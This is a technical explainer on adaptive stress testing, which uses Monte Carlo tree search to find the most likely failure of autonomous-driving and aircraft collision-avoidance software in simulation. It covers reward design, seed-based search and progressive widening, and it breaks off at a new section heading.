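# Monte Carlo tree search for generating failure scenarios in stress testing, and its limits for autonomous driving

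## Stress testing in simulation, and how tree search works

Adaptive stress testing (AST) uses a computer simulation to find the most likely way a system can fail. A search algorithm controls events that would otherwise happen by chance, such as a pedestrian's movements or a sensor's errors, and looks for the most probable sequence of them that ends in a failure. The original version of AST used Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) as its search algorithm, which is best known from programs that play board games. Researchers first applied AST to software that keeps aircraft from colliding, and later to self-driving cars.

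Simulation is useful here because road testing and formal verification both have limits. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021), a review of 86 papers, describes the number of situations that an automated car may meet as virtually infinite, so driving test miles cannot prove that the car is safe. Formal verification, the mathematical proof that a system can never break a given rule, needs a model of the system's inner workings and has difficulty with large systems. AST needs no such model because it treats the system as a black box, supplying inputs and observing what happens.

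### The parts of a simulated test

*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) gives the example of a car that starts 35 metres from a pedestrian crossing at 11.2 metres per second (about 40 km/h), while a pedestrian starts 2 metres away and walks at 1 metre per second. If the car did not brake, it would reach the crossing after about 3.1 seconds.

The system under test is the driving software and the car it controls. The environment includes the road and the pedestrian. The simulator is a program that models both the system and the environment in short time steps. In each step, the sensors measure the pedestrian's position, the software decides whether to brake, and the car and pedestrian move. The initial state consists of the positions and speeds at the start.

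A disturbance is anything random in the simulation that the tester can set instead of leaving to chance. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019), the first driving study, used six numbers per pedestrian at every time step. Two gave the pedestrian's acceleration along and across the road, and four were errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and velocity. A disturbance model is a probability distribution over these numbers. In the study's model, a pedestrian on average kept the same speed and direction, so small changes were likely and large ones rare.

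A path is one complete run, from the initial state until either the failure event occurs, here a collision between the car and the pedestrian, or time runs out. If a path has no failure, the miss distance measures how close it came to one, for instance by the gap between the two. Because the failure event involves both the car and the pedestrian, a tester cannot look for it by examining the car's software alone.

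### Three aims of testing

A tester may want three different things from a simulator. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, define them as follows, where *x* is the whole sequence of disturbances in a path and *p(x)* is its probability under the disturbance model:

- Falsification: find any *x* that leads to a failure.
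- Most likely failure analysis: among all *x* that lead to a failure, find the one with the highest *p(x)*.
- Failure probability estimation: find the total probability of all *x* that lead to a failure.

For a car approaching a pedestrian crossing, falsification means finding any collision, even one in which the pedestrian sprints off the kerb at the last instant. Most-likely-failure analysis means finding the most likely behaviour that ends in a collision. Failure probability estimation means estimating the share of all approaches to the crossing that end in a collision.

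AST searches for the most likely failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2020) justify this choice in *Adaptive Stress Testing* by noting that in many settings some failure is almost always possible. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into the wrong lane at the last moment, and no driving software could then prevent the crash. An engineer learns little from such a case. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer add that the probability of the most likely failure is an upper bound on the probability of any other failure.

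That ceiling applies only to single paths. A thousand other failing paths, each a tenth as likely as the most likely one, would together be a hundred times as likely as it. The ceiling also depends on the search having found the most likely failing path, and the same three authors warn that AST can settle on a local optimum.

Some researchers therefore prefer to estimate the failure probability. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) argues that searches for failures, including AST, tend to converge on a single failure and leave the others unexplored. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues that estimation can serve all three aims, because it finds failures along the way and the most likely of them is then easy to pick out. This argument is strong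 when the goal is certification, since a regulator needs a failure rate. A developer who is still repairing a prototype has more immediate use for one plausible failure to replay and study, which AST supplies.

### Why random sampling is slow

The simplest approach to any of these aims is direct Monte Carlo sampling, which runs the simulator many times with disturbances drawn at random from the disturbance model and counts the failures. If each run fails with probability *p*, finding the first failure takes 1/*p* runs on average, or 100,000 runs if *p* is 1 in 100,000.

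If each run has a probability *p* = 1/100,000 of failing, a tester needs 100,000 runs on average to see one failure. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so 100,000 runs have a 37% chance of finding none. A 95% chance of at least one failure requires about 300,000 runs. Estimating *p* to within about 10% (one standard error) takes around 100 failures, or ten million runs. At one second per run, 100,000 runs take 28 hours and ten million take almost four months.

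Failures of a mature system can be far rarer than that. *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2016) uses New York's taxis as an illustration. They covered about 941 million miles a year and had seven crashes with death or serious injury in 2015, or one per 134 million miles. A simulated car with the same crash rate, tested over 35 metres of road per run, would have one such crash in about six billion runs.

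Random sampling is inefficient because it doesn't use the results of earlier runs to guide later ones. Suppose that a collision requires five unusual moves by the pedestrian in succession, each with a probability of 1 in 10. Random sampling produces all five about once in 100,000 runs. If each right move also reduces the miss distance, a search that keeps what worked can find the moves one at a time, in about ten tries each, for a total of about 50 runs. Real failures seldom divide into steps this neatly, and a promising first move may lead nowhere, but the example shows what a search can gain by using the sequence of disturbances. Importance sampling, which makes failures artificially frequent and then corrects for this with weights, improves on plain sampling, but Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues note that it doesn't use the sequence.

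### Disturbances as a series of decisions

To exploit the test's sequential structure, AST models the test as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of sequential decisions. The model has states, actions available in each state, the probability of each possible next state given the current state and action, and a reward, which is a number attached to each step. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

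In AST the decision-maker is the adversary, the search algorithm that chooses the disturbances, rather than the car, as in a textbook example. A state at the crossing consists of the positions and speeds of the car and pedestrian, plus anything the driving software keeps in memory. An action is a disturbance, such as the pedestrian speeding up a little while the sensor places her half a metre too far back. The driving software then reacts, and its reaction helps determine the next state.

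The return of a path is the sum of its rewards. In AST the rewards favour paths that end in a failure and, among those, the likely ones, so the tester wants the path with the highest return. To find it, the search uses the state-action value, usually written *Q(s, a)*, which is the expected return from taking action *a* in state *s* and acting as well as possible from then on. An adversary that knew all these values could pick the disturbance with the highest value at every step, without searching. In practice the values are unknown, so the algorithm has to estimate them from simulated runs.

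### Monte Carlo tree search in four steps

If the pedestrian can only walk on, hurry or stop at each time step, the possible paths form a tree. Its root is the initial state, and three branches leave each node. After 20 time steps the full tree has about 3.5 billion paths. MCTS builds only a small part of this tree and extends it where earlier runs gave good returns.

Suppose that the search has made ten runs and that, to keep the numbers simple, the return is 1 for a collision and otherwise lies between 0 and 1, higher the closer the car came. A fresh run begins with selection. Starting at the root, the algorithm compares the options by a score:

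average return + *c* × √(ln *N* / *n*)

*N* is the number of visits to the node, *n* is the number of times the algorithm has taken this option there, and *c* is a constant that the user sets. The second term is an exploration bonus, which is larger for options the algorithm has rarely taken. This formula is called the UCT (upper confidence tree) rule.

| First move | Runs so far | Average return | Score with *c* = 0.2 | Score with *c* = 1 |
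|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk on | 6 | 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.92 |
| Hurry | 3 | 0.5 | 0.68 | 1.38 |
| Stop | 1 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 1.72 |

With *c* = 0.2, the algorithm selects "hurry", which has done best so far. With *c* = 1, it selects "stop", because a single run is weak evidence against it. Much of the skill in using MCTS is in choosing *c*. If *c* is too small, the search stays near an early lucky find, and if it is too large, the search becomes almost random.

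If *c* is 0.2, the search moves to the node "hurry". Earlier runs have continued from there with "walk on" and "hurry", but never with "stop". In the next step, expansion, the algorithm adds a node for "hurry, then stop" to the tree.

The new node has no record yet, so the algorithm uses a rollout to get a first estimate of its value. The simulator runs from the new node to the end of the path with random disturbances. In this run, the pedestrian hurries into the road and stops there, the car brakes late and narrowly misses her, and the return is 0.9.

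In the last step, called backup or backpropagation, the algorithm records the 0.9 at the new node and updates every node above it. "Hurry" now has four runs, and its average rises from 0.5 to 0.6. The root has eleven, and its average rises from 0.35 to 0.4. With its higher average, "hurry" will probably be chosen again on the next run, while the bonuses of the options not chosen grow slowly until the search tries one of them again.

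The algorithm repeats the four steps until it reaches the tester's limit on time or number of runs. It can then return the best path it has found. For long paths, Corso and colleagues describe an alternative in which the algorithm commits to the best first disturbance, moves to the resulting state and starts a new search there, keeping the part of the tree that still applies. The variant of MCTS in AST approaches the optimal solution as the number of runs grows without limit, but a tester cannot infer from this how good the answer is after 2,000 runs.

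A real pedestrian has more than three options. Acceleration and sensor error vary continuously, so no tree could list every possible value. AST therefore chooses random seeds instead of the disturbances themselves and limits how fast new branches are added. The Stanford AI Lab, in an overview of black-box safety validation, points out that MCTS always starts its runs from the initial state and is guided only by the reward, so it can be used even when the simulator exposes almost none of its internal state.

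Engineers also use MCTS to plan a car's own driving. In that case, the branches of the tree represent the car's possible manoeuvres, and the reward favours safe and steady progress. In AST, the branches represent the pedestrian's possible movements and the sensor's possible errors, and the driving software stays unchanged.

### Origins of the method

Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced AST in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, presented at the Digital Avionics Systems Conference in Prague in September 2015. The researchers came from Carnegie Mellon University, Stanford, NASA's Ames Research Center and MIT Lincoln Laboratory. They already used MCTS in this paper, to test a prototype of ACAS X, software that gives pilots instructions for avoiding another aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration was then developing ACAS X to replace an older system.

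Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) gave a fuller account in a preprint, which the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published in December 2020. It describes the version of tree search that uses seeds, and adds a way to look for failures that occur in a new system but not in the one it replaces. By the time the journal version came out, Koren and colleagues had already applied the method to driving. They presented their study of a car at a pedestrian crossing at the IEEE Intelligent Vehicles Symposium in 2018 and released the preprint in February 2019. They ran MCTS alongside a second search algorithm, deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network to choose the disturbances.

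## How the adversary is rewarded for likely failures

Tree search and deep reinforcement learning both look for the path with the highest return, so whether they find the most likely failure depends on how the tester sets the rewards.

### The objective and the three-part reward

In their 2020 journal article, Lee and colleagues state the objective as follows. Among all paths that end in a failure event, find the one with the largest product

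*p*(*x*₀ | *s*₀) × *p*(*x*₁ | *s*₁) × … × *p*(*x*ₙ | *s*ₙ)

Here *x*₀ is the first disturbance, *x*ₙ is the last, and *p*(*x* | *s*) is the disturbance model's probability for disturbance *x* in state *s*. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that disturbances at different time steps are independent. Real sensor errors often persist, so a model that draws each error independently will make a run of ten similar errors look much rarer than it is.

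The adversary receives one reward per time step, of three possible kinds:

- If the run ends in a failure event, the reward is a fixed bonus *R*_E, which is zero or more.
- If the run ends without a failure, the reward is −*d*, where *d* is the miss distance.
- At every other step, the reward is log *p*(*x* | *s*), the logarithm of the disturbance's probability.

The reward uses logarithms because reinforcement learning maximises a sum of rewards, while the objective is a product of probabilities, and the log of a product is the sum of the logs. For example, 0.9 × 0.09 is 0.081, and the natural logs of the two factors, −0.105 and −2.408, add up to −2.513, which is the log of 0.081. A larger number always has a larger log, so of two failing paths, the one with the larger sum of logs also has the larger product. A disturbance with probability 0.9 lowers the adversary's total reward by about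 0.1, and one with probability 0.01 lowers it by about 4.6.

Reinforcement learning often discounts later rewards, but Lee and colleagues do not. With a discount, an unlikely disturbance late in the run would be penalized less than the same disturbance early on, and the sum of rewards would no longer match the path's probability.

### Three paths at the crossing

Suppose a run has three disturbances, and at each step the pedestrian walks on with probability 0.9, hurries with probability 0.09 or stops with probability 0.01. The table compares a safe path, in which the car misses her by 2 metres, with two collisions.

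| Path | Disturbances | Probability | Sum of logs | Return if *R*_E = 2 | Return if *R*_E = 6 | Return if *R*_E = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe path | walk on, walk on, walk on | 0.729 | −0.32 | −2.32 | −2.32 | −2.32 |
| Unlikely collision | hurry, stop, stop | 0.000009 | −11.62 | −9.62 | −5.62 | 88.38 |
| Likelier collision | hurry, walk on, stop | 0.00081 | −7.12 | −5.12 | −1.12 | 92.88 |

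With a bonus of 2, the safe path has the highest return, so a search that had tried all three paths would select the one where the pedestrian keeps walking and no collision occurs. With a bonus of 100, the more likely collision has the highest return, as it should.

A bonus of 6 also ranks the likelier collision first, but it ranks the unlikely collision below the safe path. If the search had found only the unlikely collision and the safe path, it would report the safe path, and the tester would not learn about the collision.

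### An error in the published derivation

Lee and colleagues argue that maximising this reward also maximises the AST objective, and they give a short derivation. Its early lines correctly write the return as the sum of the log probabilities, plus *R*_E if the path fails or minus *d* if it does not. In the last line, they replace that sum with the product of the probabilities but leave *R*_E and *d* unchanged, which they justify by the "convexity of the logarithm function".

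This step is not valid. The logarithm is concave, not convex, and neither property would justify the step. Because the logarithm is increasing, log *P* and *P* can be swapped when two paths differ only in *P*. If other terms also differ, the swap can change the order of the paths. In the example with *R*_E = 2, the last line of the derivation gives the safe path 0.729 − 2 = −1.27 and the more likely collision 2.00081, so the collision ranks first. The line before it gives −2.32 and −5.12, so the safe path ranks first.

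The difference affects the choice of *R*_E. A product of probabilities lies between 0 and 1, so the last line suggests that any bonus above 1 puts every failure ahead of every safe path. A sum of log probabilities has no lower limit, and for a path with a probability of one in a million it is −13.8.

Two weaker statements do hold. Any two failing paths receive the same bonus, so the likelier of them always has the higher return. And a failing path beats a safe path exactly when

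*R*_E + *d* > (sum of logs of the safe path) − (sum of logs of the failing path)

where *d* is the miss distance of the safe path. In the example, the right-hand side is 6.80 for the likelier collision and 11.30 for the unlikely one. Since *d* is 2, the bonus must exceed 4.80 in one case and 9.30 in the other. The search has the correct target if the most likely failure passes this test against every safe path.

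Just below the derivation, Lee and colleagues say in words that the difference between *R*_E and −*d* must be "sufficiently large". The method therefore works despite the faulty algebra, although they don't say how large is sufficient. With true probabilities, the logs of a safe path cannot add up to more than 0, so a failure with probability *P* scores higher than every safe path if *R*_E is greater than −log *P*. A bonus of 50 is enough for any failure with a probability above about 2 × 10⁻²².

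### Guiding the search before it finds a failure

In 2015, Lee and colleagues' first version of the reward gave 0 for a failure and minus infinity for a run that ended without one. This version doesn't require choosing a bonus. The return of a failing path is exactly the log of its probability, and no safe path can score higher. But a near miss and a wide miss both score minus infinity. Lee and colleagues noted that, with this reward, the algorithm searched for failures largely by plain Monte Carlo sampling. For all their tests of ACAS X, they replaced the infinite penalty with a large one that shrank as the aircraft came closer together.

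Koren and colleagues, in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, write the reward with two adjustable numbers, α and β. A failure earns 0, and a run without one earns −α − β*f*, where *f* is a measure of distance from failure. This is equivalent to a reward of *R*_E for a failure and −*d* otherwise, because every path receives exactly one final reward, so subtracting *R*_E from all the returns leaves their order unchanged. The subtraction changes the two rewards to 0 and −*R*_E − *d*, so α corresponds to the bonus *R*_E, and β sets how much each unit of distance counts.

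For the car at the crossing, the listed values are 100,000 for α and 10,000 for β, and *f* is the distance between car and pedestrian at the end of the run. Both values are printed with a minus sign, which would reward runs without a collision if the formula were used as written. For a standard control problem, in which a cart must balance a pole while the adversary pushes it, the values are 10,000 and 1,000. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) also recommends very large values, so that the search finds a failure before it starts to optimise likelihood.

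The size of β matters because the log terms can outweigh the reward for a smaller miss distance. In the example, hurrying lowers the adversary's reward by 2.3 more than walking on does. If a metre of miss distance is worth 1, hurrying raises the total reward only when it brings the pedestrian more than 2.3 metres closer to the car. At 10,000 per metre, a quarter of a millimetre is enough. When there is no miss distance to use, Lee and colleagues suggest a large negative constant for every run that ends safely. Only the log terms then distinguish one safe path from another, and because they favour ordinary behaviour, they may lead the search away from failures. Later researchers developed other ways to search without a miss distance.

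Very large penalties can also obscure which failures are more likely. The two collisions in the table differ by 4.5, which is tiny beside a penalty of 100,000. An algorithm that estimates returns from noisy averages may not reliably detect that difference, in which case it finds failures but not the likely ones.

The choice of distance also affects the search. For aircraft, Lee and colleagues use the straight-line distance at the closest point, which they call a good measure because it falls as the aircraft approach each other and reaches its minimum at a near mid-air collision (NMAC). That is only roughly true, because an NMAC requires the aircraft to be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically. Two aircraft that pass 490 feet apart horizontally and 90 feet apart vertically have an NMAC at a distance of 498 feet, but if one passes 150 feet directly above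 the other, they are much closer and there is no NMAC. The bonus still identifies failures, but the miss distance can send the search towards a path that is further from failing.

### Path length and units

A path that fails early adds up fewer log terms than one that fails late. With true probabilities, this difference needs no correction, because the probability of a collision after ten steps already includes every way the world might have gone on afterwards.

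Most disturbances in a simulator are continuous, however, so *p* is a probability density, or probability per unit of the disturbance. A density can be greater than 1, and its value depends on the unit of measurement. For example, if a sensor error follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, an error of exactly 10 centimetres has a density of 2.42 per metre, or 0.0242 per centimetre. The natural logs of these two values are +0.88 and −3.72.

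Now compare two collisions, one after 10 steps and one after 20, with an error of 10 centimetres at every step.

| Unit of the sensor error | Sum of logs, 10 steps | Sum of logs, 20 steps | Path with the higher return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metres | 8.8 | 17.7 | The later collision |
| Centimetres | −37.2 | −74.4 | The earlier collision |

Changing the unit reverses the result, even though the simulated events are the same. Paths of equal length don't have this problem, because a change of unit adds the same amount to each.

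The unit also affects how failures compare with safe paths, because a safe path runs until time is up and a failing one usually stops earlier. In metres, each extra step can earn the adversary up to 1.38, the log of the highest possible density. Over 50 steps, the total can reach 69, so a bonus that would be ample for probabilities may be too small for densities.

One remedy is to divide each density by its maximum before taking the logarithm. The units cancel, the most likely disturbance has a reward of zero, and every other disturbance has a negative reward. For a normal distribution, the reward for a disturbance *z* standard deviations from the mean is −*z*²/2. The first driving study used a related distance from the mean instead of the log-probability.

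Published densities need the same caution. In 2015, Lee and colleagues reported densities of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for an encounter between two aircraft and 5.8 × 10⁻⁷ for one between three. They present these as relative measures of likelihood, not as probabilities. The second density is about a hundred billion times the first, but this ratio doesn't show how much more likely the second encounter is, because the third aircraft adds disturbances of its own and the two densities therefore have different units.

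### Severity, and the contrast with falsification

The reward for finding a failure does not depend on its severity. The adversary earns the same bonus whether the car touches the pedestrian at walking pace or hits her at 40 km/h. Lee and colleagues chose this deliberately so that, once the search has found a failure, it focuses only on making the path more likely. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) changes the reward to include severity as well as likelihood. Later driving studies added rewards for blame, variety and realism.

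Falsification, the search for any failure, usually uses a different score. The tester writes the safety requirement as a formula in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about events over time. For aircraft, the requirement is that no two are ever less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same time. A program uses the formula to calculate a path's robustness, a number that is positive if the path meets the requirement and negative if it violates it, and whose size shows by how much. In *Probabilistic Temporal Logic Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Abbas, Fainekos and colleagues (2011) guided their search towards paths with lower robustness and found violations more consistently than with uniform random sampling.

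Under the usual rules for calculating robustness, an encounter in which the aircraft come within 490 feet horizontally and 90 feet vertically scores −10, and a direct hit scores −100. A search that minimises robustness therefore selects the direct hit, however improbable the manoeuvres that lead to it. AST gives both encounters the same bonus, so the more likely one scores higher. Lee and colleagues call this the key difference between their work and existing falsification methods. Falsification strictly requires only one violation, and the difference shrinks when a tester stops at the first one found.

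AST leaves the choice of *d* to the user, so a tester could use robustness instead of straight-line distance. Robustness changes sign exactly where the failure begins, which avoids the mismatch between distance and NMACs. But Corso and colleagues point out that variables with large numerical values can dominate the robustness score. Rescaling them helps, but the tester must know their ranges in advance.

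Corso and colleagues describe two ways to add a path's likelihood, *p*, to a falsification score, where lower is better. The first scores safe paths by their distance from failure and failing paths by −*p*, so every failure ranks ahead of every safe path. The second subtracts λ*p* from every path's distance score, where λ is a user-set weight. The Stanford AI Lab describes the first as the ideal but says the second may be easier to optimise in practice.

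The last line of the derivation by Lee and colleagues has this weighted form, with λ = 1. This objective is usable, but their reward implements a different one. If both collisions in the example have a distance score of 0, a weight of 1 ranks the three paths correctly, while a weight of 3 ranks the safe path first. Even with a weight of 1, the two collisions differ by only 0.0008 because their probabilities are both so close to zero. With logarithms, they differ by 4.5.

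## How the tree search picks each disturbance

The rewards rank complete paths, but the adversary must build a path one disturbance at a time. In their journal article, Lee and colleagues choose each disturbance with an algorithm they call Monte Carlo tree search for seed-action simulators (MCTS-SA). It follows the four steps of ordinary MCTS and adds a way to search simulators that do not expose their internal state.

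### Seeds in place of disturbances

Tree search depends on returning to earlier states. To try a new move after "hurry", for instance, the algorithm has to restore the car, the pedestrian and the driving software to their states just after the pedestrian hurried. Many simulators cannot do this. The Federal Aviation Administration supplied the ACAS X prototype as a compiled program that keeps memory between calls, and the researchers could not read or set that memory.

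MCTS-SA solves this problem with seeds. A simulator gets its random numbers from a generator, which turns a starting number, the seed, into a long sequence of numbers that look random. The same seed always produces the same sequence, so setting the seed before a time step fixes the disturbance in that step, if all the simulator's randomness comes from the generator. The adversary picks a seed, and the simulator uses it to draw a disturbance from the disturbance model.

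A list of seeds can then represent a state. For example, the list 17, 52, 8 represents the state that the simulator reaches after a reset and three time steps with these seeds. The algorithm has no access to the positions and speeds in that state. It returns to the state by resetting the simulator and replaying the three seeds.

Lee and colleagues already asked for only a few basic simulator controls in 2015. The journal version needs three:

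- Initialize resets the simulator to the same initial state every time.
- Step takes a seed, draws a disturbance and advances the simulation by one time step. It returns the probability of the disturbance, whether the failure event has occurred, and the miss distance.
- IsTerminal reports whether the run has ended, either in a failure or at the maximum number of steps.

The system under test remains a black box, but the rest of the simulator must output how likely each disturbance was. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* therefore calls the rest of the simulator a gray box.

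### One run of the algorithm

The tree starts empty, and the best return so far starts at minus infinity. Each run then goes through these steps:

1. Initialise. The algorithm resets the simulator and starts an empty list of seeds.
2. Widen. At a node in the tree, it adds one to the node's visit count. If the node has few seeds for its number of visits, the algorithm draws a new one at random.
3. Select. It picks the seed with the highest score at that node, runs the simulator for one step with it and adds it to the list. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it reaches a list that is not yet in the tree.
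4. Expand. It adds this list to the tree as a new node, with no visits and no seeds of its own.
5. Roll out. It continues with random seeds until the run ends.
6. Back up. For every seed it selected inside the tree, it updates the average return, counting only the rewards from that step to the end of the run.
7. Record. If the return of the whole path is the highest so far, it stores the return and the complete list of seeds, including those from the rollout.

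AST needs the last step because the tester wants the whole path, while a game-playing program using ordinary MCTS only has to find the best next move. Lee and colleagues expect the best path to come from a rollout, and the tree doesn't record the seeds used in rollouts. When the search ends, the algorithm returns the stored list, which an engineer can replay to watch the failure.

The backup step scores a seed by the average of all the runs through it, although the tester wants the single best path. If one seed led to a collision once and to wide misses nine times, while another led to ten near misses, the second may well have the better average. The averages become a better guide as visits accumulate, because the search increasingly favours the good continuations, but after six visits it has barely begun to do so.

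### Choosing between old and new seeds

The selection score is the UCT rule from ordinary tree search, with a seed *x* as the option and a list of seeds *s* as the node:

*Q*(*s*, *x*) + *c* × √(ln *N*(*s*) / *N*(*s*, *x*))

Here *Q*(*s*, *x*) is the seed's average return, and *N*(*s*) and *N*(*s*, *x*) are the numbers of visits to the node and to the seed. An untried seed has *N*(*s*, *x*) = 0 and therefore an infinite bonus, so the algorithm always tries a new seed immediately.

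This rule alone is not enough, because a generator typically accepts billions of seeds. If the algorithm tried every seed at a node before repeating one, it would never repeat any, and each average would rest on a single run. Progressive widening prevents this. The algorithm draws a new seed only if the number of seeds already at the node is below

*k* × *N*(*s*)^α

where *k* and α are constants that the user sets. In all their aircraft tests, Lee and colleagues used *k* = 0.5, α = 0.85 and *c* = 100, with at most 50 time steps per run. The number of runs varied: 2,000 for each encounter between two aircraft, 1,000 for three aircraft, and 3,000 when they compared two collision avoidance systems.

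On an example node's tenth visit, the limit is 0.5 × 10^0.85 = 3.54 seeds. The node already has four, so the algorithm compares those instead of drawing a new one. The returns in this example are invented, and they are large because the miss distance is in feet.

| Seed | Runs so far | Average return | Score with *c* = 100 | Score with *c* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 5 | −900 | −832 | −893 |
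| 52 | 2 | −950 | −843 | −939 |
| 8 | 1 | −1,300 | −1,148 | −1,285 |
| 91 | 1 | −960 | −808 | −945 |

With *c* = 100, the algorithm picks seed 91, which has been run only once and has an average not far below the best. With *c* = 10, it would pick seed 17. It doesn't pick seed 8 in either case, because that seed's average is 400 below seed 17's and the bonus is too small to close the gap.

If the run through seed 91 earns −700 from this node onwards, the seed's average rises from −960 to −830, the best of the four. On the eleventh visit the limit is 3.84, so the algorithm again chooses among the existing seeds. On the twelfth the limit reaches 4.13, so the algorithm adds a fifth seed to the node.

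The effect of *c* depends on the scale of the returns. If the tester measured the miss distance in metres instead of feet, the differences between the average returns would shrink to about a third, and *c* = 100 would make the search explore much more. The published value therefore does not carry over to a simulator with a different reward.

### How much of a path the tree controls

With the published settings, the widening rule gives a node the following number of seeds:

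| Visits to the node | Seeds at the node | Average visits per seed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 2.0 |
| 50 | 14 | 3.6 |
| 500 | 99 | 5.1 |
| 2,000 | 320 | 6.3 |

After 2,000 runs, the root has about 320 seeds, and the algorithm has tried each about six times on average. After six runs, a node has two seeds of its own, since the algorithm does not count the run that creates the node. Each of those seeds has been tried two or three times, and the nodes below them have had one or two runs. If visits were even, most branches would end after three or four steps, and the rollout would draw the other 46 or so steps of a 50-step path at random.

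Visits are uneven in practice because the selection rule favours some seeds over others. If one of the 320 seeds at the root has an average return 100 higher than the rest, which are all equal, the scores balance when that seed has about 250 runs and each of the others has five or six. Its branch then grows further than the others, but the widening rule slows this growth by dividing the 250 runs among about 55 seeds at its node.

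The tree can grow at most 24 steps deep, however the visits are distributed. Each new seed takes at least one run, so the root uses 320 of its 2,000 runs on first tries, and each node below it loses runs in a similar way. A branch would reach 24 steps only if every remaining run followed it, and even then more than half of a 50-step path would be chosen at random.

More runs help only a little, because α = 0.85 puts most of them into new seeds. The average number of visits per seed grows with the 0.15th power of the number of runs, so doubling that average takes about 100 times as many runs. A lower α would produce a narrower and deeper tree. With α = 0.5, the root would have 23 seeds after 2,000 runs, each with almost 90 visits, but the search would choose its first disturbance from 23 candidates instead of 320.

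A short tree can still be useful when a failure depends on an early move. In an encounter between aircraft, for example, an early turn can lead to a conflict even if the aircraft fly normally afterward. The search can find that turn, and the rollouts can simulate the rest. A failure that depends on a precise move near the end of the run is harder to find because the algorithm has to sample that move by chance.

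### What seeds cost

Using seeds makes the search simple to set up because the tester only needs to control the simulator's global seed, which Lee and colleagues describe as generally easy. The algorithm is also the same whether a disturbance consists of one number or a hundred. However, the adversary loses most of its control over the disturbances.

One drawback of choosing disturbances by seed is that the search cannot refine a good one. If a pedestrian's acceleration of 0.8 metres per second squared almost causes a collision, the obvious next value to try is 0.9. But consecutive seeds can give unrelated disturbances, so seed 41 may give an acceleration of 0.8 and seed 42 a sudden stop. The search can only keep drawing seeds until one happens to give a value near 0.9. If that takes 100 seeds, the widening rule requires about 500 visits to the node, a quarter of the budget.

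The search draws new seeds uniformly, which is the same as drawing disturbances with their probabilities under the disturbance model, so it rarely tries a rare disturbance. A disturbance with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a 27% chance of being among the 320 seeds at the root, and a 0.3% chance at a node with three seeds. This keeps implausible behaviour out of most paths, which suits a search for likely failures, but the search may miss a failure that needs one unusual event late in the run.

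A single seed sets everything random in a time step, including the moves of all road users, so the adversary cannot keep one pedestrian's move and change another's. If a collision requires a 1-in-10 move from each of two pedestrians at the same moment, only 1 seed in 100 gives both. The root, with 320 seeds, would almost certainly have such a seed, but a node with three seeds would have one only 3% of the time. An adversary that set each pedestrian's move separately could find the right move for one and keep it while searching for the other's.

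A seed that works well at one node may also be useless at another, because the disturbance model can depend on the state, in which case the same seed produces different disturbances in different states. The tree treats each node's seeds separately, so results from one branch do not guide seed selection in another.

Researchers still use the seed method, and in August 2026 Elhagrasy, Hill and Ivanov applied it to computer chips. *Adaptive Sequential Test Planning for Multi-Mechanism Reliability Qualification* uses MCTS-SA to plan wear tests in which each seed selects a voltage, a current, a temperature and a duration. AST searches for failures, but the goal here is to wear a chip enough to measure one kind of ageing without destroying it through another. Over 5,000 simulated tests, the success rate rose from 20% in the first 500 to more than 54% in the last 500.

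Using seeds has another drawback when there are few options, as in their set-up. The test settings have 4 × 6 × 3 × 4 = 288 combinations, while the seeds run from 0 to about 4.3 billion, so about 15 million seeds produce each combination. A node with 20 random seeds has about an even chance of containing the same combination twice, and the search treats the duplicates as different actions. The adversary could choose directly from the 288 combinations here. Lee and colleagues avoid the problem because their disturbances are continuous, so two seeds practically never give the same one.

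### Running time

Lee and colleagues give the running time of the search as proportional to

number of runs × (time to reset + average steps per run × time per step)

If a reset takes 2 seconds and a step takes 0.1 seconds, a run of 50 steps takes 7 seconds, and 2,000 runs take 14,000 seconds, or just under four hours. At ten seconds per step, the same search takes more than eleven days. Later researchers shortened such searches by reusing stored results and using neural networks to guide the choice of disturbances.

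Every run starts from the initial state, so the simulator must recompute any steps that the run shares with earlier ones. This replay adds little computation with the published settings. If the tree covers about four of the 50 steps, saving and restoring the simulator's state would avoid at most 8% of the steps. Replay would add more time with a deep tree or a slow reset.

### Double progressive widening

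Koren and colleagues say that the original AST method for aircraft used MCTS with double progressive widening. Two later driving studies, *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) and *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (2020), use the same variant.

"Double" refers to a second limit on how many next states can follow an action. *Monte Carlo \*-Minimax Search* (2013) explains that ordinary progressive widening makes a tree grow deeper first and then slowly wider, and that the double version extends the idea to points where the outcome is random. For example, a tester might let the adversary set the pedestrian's acceleration but leave the sensor noise to chance. Without the second limit, the same acceleration would lead to a slightly different state every time, and the algorithm would never visit a state twice. Once the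 limit is reached, the algorithm reuses one of the states it has already seen.

In MCTS-SA, a seed fixes all the randomness in a step, including the sensor noise, so only one next state can follow it. The journal article therefore limits the number of seeds and drops the second limit, which is on the number of next states.

### Tree search over regions of the input

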